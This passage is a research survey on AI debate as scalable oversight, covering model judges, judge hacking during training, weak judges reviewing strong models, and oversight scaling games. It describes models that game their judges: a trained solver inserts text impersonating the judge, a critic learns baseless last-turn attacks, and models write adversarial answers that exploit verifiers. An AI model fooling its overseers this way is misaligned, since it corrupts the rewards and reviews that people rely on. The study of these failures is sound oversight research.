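Researchers have tried debate on subjective questions, so far mostly with models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 that four models answered consistently when the questions were reworded. The models then debated one another, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

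Before some debates, models read a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, then chose which side to defend. They often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, and rarely switched without such a description. This is a problem for the original form of debate, where debaters choose their own answers. If both choose whatever the judge already believes, nobody presents the arguments that might change the judge's mind.

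When the debaters took turns, speaking second was a clear advantage in all but one pairing of models. The judge chose the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it in 84.5% of judgments when debaters wrote simultaneously and 85.9% when they took turns. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions. But some questions were easy, such as whether to accept a bribe, so the judge may have been consistent because it recognised the better side.

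Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' beliefs. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so the arguments it rated higher were not always the ones that persuaded the judge.

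Model judges may be a poor guide to human judges. In their later study of factual questions, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one condition, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop could be due to chance.

Format also matters when models deliberate without a judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them most. When pairs of models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to follow whichever model had answered before it. GPT-4.1 also cleared the person telling the story in about 80% of its first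 verdicts, while the other two did so in just over half. Choosing a different model as judge could therefore change many verdicts before any argument began.

### What to measure instead of accuracy

UK AISI's research agenda on human error assumes that an AI system's output has a true quality, at least in theory, even if raters cannot see it, so researchers can ask how often raters are wrong. For the health authority's choice of w, researchers have no correct answer to compare with the raters' judgments. Irving and Askell describe the general difficulty: if a source of truth existed, developers could train on it directly, but without one they cannot measure whether debate found the right answer.

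Researchers can still score parts of a debate. In the budget example, they could check whether judges end up with the right attendance figure and understand who benefits from screening. They could also change a detail that should not matter, as in the résumé example, and count how many verdicts change. Showing the same arguments to two groups in opposite orders would test whether judges reach a stable view. With about 390 people in each group, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%.

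Stable answers can still be bad. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to write moral arguments that the model itself rated highly. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But its tendency to side with whoever told the story hardly changed, going from 45.3% to 44.0%, and it became more willing to accept users' framing of their problems. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables, which have a reference answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

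Researchers can also compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among people, as *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does for real dilemmas. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) makes this comparison for kidney allocation and also considers how often people are undecided. It reports that models can appear to match people in clear cases while diverging sharply in contested ones, so an average over all cases could hide the divergence. Matching the spread would preserve the disagreement among the 100 residents, but also their prejudices and factual mistakes.

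A test closer to Irving and Askell's target would ask the same people for their verdict again weeks later, after they had checked the facts and heard the strongest objections to it. If most of them gave the same answer, their first verdict would at least have matched their considered view. The trained debaters would have to stay away during those weeks, because a view that lasts only while someone keeps defending it is weak evidence of what people would conclude for themselves.

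## Handing the judge's role to a model

In practice, a model gives most of the verdicts during training. Researchers running a test can wait weeks for people's considered views, but a training run needs thousands of verdicts. In one small experiment, a language model wrote 64 answers to school mathematics problems at each of 150 training steps. A person who spent one minute on each of those 9,600 answers would need four 40-hour weeks to judge a single run.

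Some model judges are trained on people's verdicts to stand in for human judges, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Others are general language models that follow written instructions. Most published experiments use general models, often ones weaker than the debaters.

### Where the human decisions go

If a model judges the hospital debate, no person has to read the line of documentation about the clock. People still shape the verdict through the judge's training examples and instructions, and by checking its work.

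A model trained on human judges' verdicts copies those judges' systematic errors. Someone also has to choose which debates the humans judge. On kinds of questions those debates don't cover, the verdict depends on how the model generalises, which nobody decided.

The judge's instructions can make its job easier or harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind told the judge to rule on the final answer to a mathematics problem, whatever it thought of the reasoning. This suited the experiment because the researchers had an answer key. But under this rule, finding a wrong step doesn't settle the debate, since the final answer may still be right. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate should save it from doing.

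Human spot checks can miss the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong in 1% of debates, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The checks soon go out of date, because the debaters keep learning what the model approves. A person who shares the model's blind spot will confirm its mistakes.

Using a model as the judge might cut the number of human decisions from thousands to a few hundred, but each mistake can do more harm. A badly worded instruction to the model can affect every reward in the run, whereas a human judge's mistake about one debate affects only that debate's reward.

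### When debate helps a weaker model judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison that used models in every role, with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. When models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

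In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their debates, a proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge labelled it correct or incorrect. They compared debate with open consultancy, which had no critic. The judge could always see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

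They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
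| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. A simpler instruction to the judge cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points.

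Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the two failures, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

In their post on the results, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate to supply rewards on a new kind of question. Measuring the critic's advantage requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where people most need help.

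In the three successful pairings, judges did as well after reading only the critic's opening statement as after the full debate, and they reached the same verdict both ways at least 94% of the time. The judges were reviewing whole solutions with a critic's help, which is closer to recursive reward modelling than to a long debate that ends on a leaf claim.

### Why most mistakes approve wrong answers

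The proposer's explanation helps a judge follow a correct solution, but it can also lead the judge to adopt the proposer's mistaken view of the problem. A critic gives the judge a reason to look again, such as an input on which the program fails. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It started out rejecting correct solutions too readily, and the largest change was that it accepted more of them.

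The critics also erred towards approval, missing flaws more often than they invented them. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly approving an answer the more serious error in training, since it teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable. Wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. However, they did not train these critics to win, and such training can push errors towards rejection.

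### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates about science and technology to model judges and collected more than 75,000 verdicts. Among five commercial models with no special instructions, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash went from 93% to 96%, which could be due to chance, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

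In other tests, judges were instructed to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after, whereas people who started with a false belief had improved. The model may have been following its instruction, so it is doubtful that it imitated a person who is mistaken but open to correction.

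Larger panels of judges did not help. After a debate, the majority vote was right 54% of the time with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The design left little room for a larger panel to do better, because Carro and colleagues gave the false belief to most of the judges in half the panels.

The mix of judges seemed to matter more. When panels of seven drew on five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Judges in the minority on identical panels abandoned a right answer 17% of the time and corrected a wrong one 9% of the time. On mixed panels, they abandoned a right answer 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time. This supports the case for juries whose members have different blind spots, at least when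 the debaters have not trained to exploit those blind spots.

### Training debaters against a model judge

These experiments did not train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using reading questions with assigned answers. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training, but they found no such benefit from consultancy training.

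In the DeepMind experiment, the model could choose its own answers. Alice, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems. Bob, the same model in another role, criticised each solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the comparison runs, the judge voted on Alice's solutions without criticism from Bob.

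Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose and then fell while her rewards kept increasing, the usual sign of reward hacking. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice stayed near her best accuracy.

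At its peak, Alice's accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. A reference run that rewarded her directly from the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the weak judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three runs without Bob and four with him. It is more useful that accuracy stayed high, because developers without an answer key can't see when it starts to fall and so don't know when to stop.

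The models also learned more slowly in the debate runs, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train Bob, so some of the hacking may only have been delayed. But after about 40% of training, newer versions of Alice and Bob no longer did consistently better against older ones, which suggests that both had largely stopped improving.

### Rewards override the debaters' instructions

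In most runs, the researchers told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he got more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. When they told him to attack her solution as strongly as he could, he ended up behaving the same way. In some runs, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but because of the rewards she learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

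Humans still chose the judge's instructions, the reward rule and the limits on the players. Bob's word limit was especially important because the judge favoured long criticism. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented judge hacking in these runs, but a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

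Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless criticism. In some debates, the critic said a solution looked correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The DeepMind researchers point out that this experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, and limited how long the model could reason.

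Solutions can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then right 90% of the time. If harsh criticism later makes it approve only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, its verdicts are right 45% of the time. Correct solutions still get more reward on average, so training favours them, though the gap in approval rates has shrunk from 80 percentage points to eight. A hospital that used this judge to approve software changes would reject nearly all of them.

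A weak judge also limits what an honest critic can achieve. Bob learned to label solutions correct or incorrect reasonably well when the DeepMind researchers trained him with the answer key, but he improved slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Another round of argument can make up for some weakness in the judge. After the researchers weakened the judge further, letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy almost back to its level in debates with the standard judge.

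### The judge's ability and the gap

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the speed and depth of judge hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the model being trained. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and paired them with eight judges in 12 combinations, without a critic. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Of the wrong answers a judge would have rejected at the start, the fooled share is the proportion it later accepts.

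Judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any combination. Under one weak judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. One of the better judges accepted a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge was at least part of the problem for that model. The smaller model still made no detectable gain.

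Better judges tended to be fooled less. Wang measured a judge's ability as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The correlation between this ability and the fooled share was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the gap in ability and the fooled share was −0.30 and could be zero. Across model families, size was a poor predictor of the fooled share. Judges with seven or eight billion parameters had fooled shares of 37%, 67% and 85%, depending on the family.

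The results on speed are less clear. If the gap between judge and model determined how quickly the judge was fooled, a judge with a larger lead should take longer to fool. But in one comparison that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead reached a fooled share of one-half after about 26 steps, while the judge with the smaller lead took about 90. Across all 12 combinations, the data cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability.

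The study hardly covers the case that matters most for scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the smaller one solved problems about as well as the model it judged. The DeepMind experiment used a weaker judge, and weakening it further led to faster hacking. But this both lowered the judge's ability and widened the gap between judge and model, so either could explain the faster hacking.

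Training the judge further may not solve the problem. Wang cites work by Huang and others in which models could still exploit more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially ones that had been fine-tuned. Models trained to stand in for human judges may have the same weakness. Judges that reason before they answer may be harder to fool, but Wang also cites a study by Yixin Liu and others in which models trained against such judges scored well with a stronger judge partly by writing adversarial answers.

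### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels and others, models oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Models earn a separate Elo rating for each role in each game. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

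Engels and others then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used that score to measure general ability. They modelled a player's skill at a game as flat until the player has enough general ability to play, then rising in a straight line until extra ability no longer helps.

In their chain of overseers, each Guard checks the next, and every step has to succeed. Four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed about 66% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

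| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's score of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though it is much higher than the other games' scores. The trend with ability is more encouraging, because on the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. But in Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked.

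The success rates are extrapolations that assume the straight lines continue without levelling off and each step succeeds or fails independently. Real steps may affect one another, which could make a chain more or less reliable than calculated. The pattern in debate also depended on the questions, since better models were hardly better judges on one of the four sets.

The Houdinis were ordinary models that followed a prompt and had not trained against the Guards. Bob's behaviour in the DeepMind runs shows how much training can change a debater, so the line for debaters may not stay flat. People never played the Guard, so the model has no rating for a human judge and cannot be used to estimate how far above people a given AI system would be.

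### From model judges to people

Some of these results may apply without any comparison to people. The DeepMind researchers suggest that companies may realistically use each generation of models to judge the next. A model judge would then be part of the real system, and people would influence it most through the first judge's training and instructions.

Human judges may also fail in similar ways. Training reinforces whatever wins, whether the judge is a person or a model. People can also be swayed by volume, as when AI models persuaded them with many quick claims. A length limit that protects a model judge might therefore protect a human judge too.

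However, the DeepMind judge and debaters came from the same family of models and had similar training, so their weaknesses may be unusually similar. People would probably notice a solution that says the judge agrees with it, but they get tired and respond to flattery. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people also improved more than most models, though they started with much lower accuracy and so had more room to improve.

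The DeepMind judge was also only modestly weaker than Alice. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, compared with 77% for the best-trained version of Alice. It could therefore check many solutions by solving the problems itself, which a person judging research far beyond their own ability could not do. The main training experiments used mathematics, where researchers had an answer key. Without one, as with questions of value or questions about systems nobody can test, they might not have noticed that Alice's rewards were rising while her answers got worse.

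Researchers could test whether the tricks that fool a model judge also fool people by saving debates from different stages of a training run and showing them to people. If people approved more wrong answers from the later stages, the tricks probably work on them too. If they didn't, people might still be vulnerable to tricks the debaters never had a reason to learn. The more closely a learned judge imitates people, the more of the tricks that fool it should also fool them.
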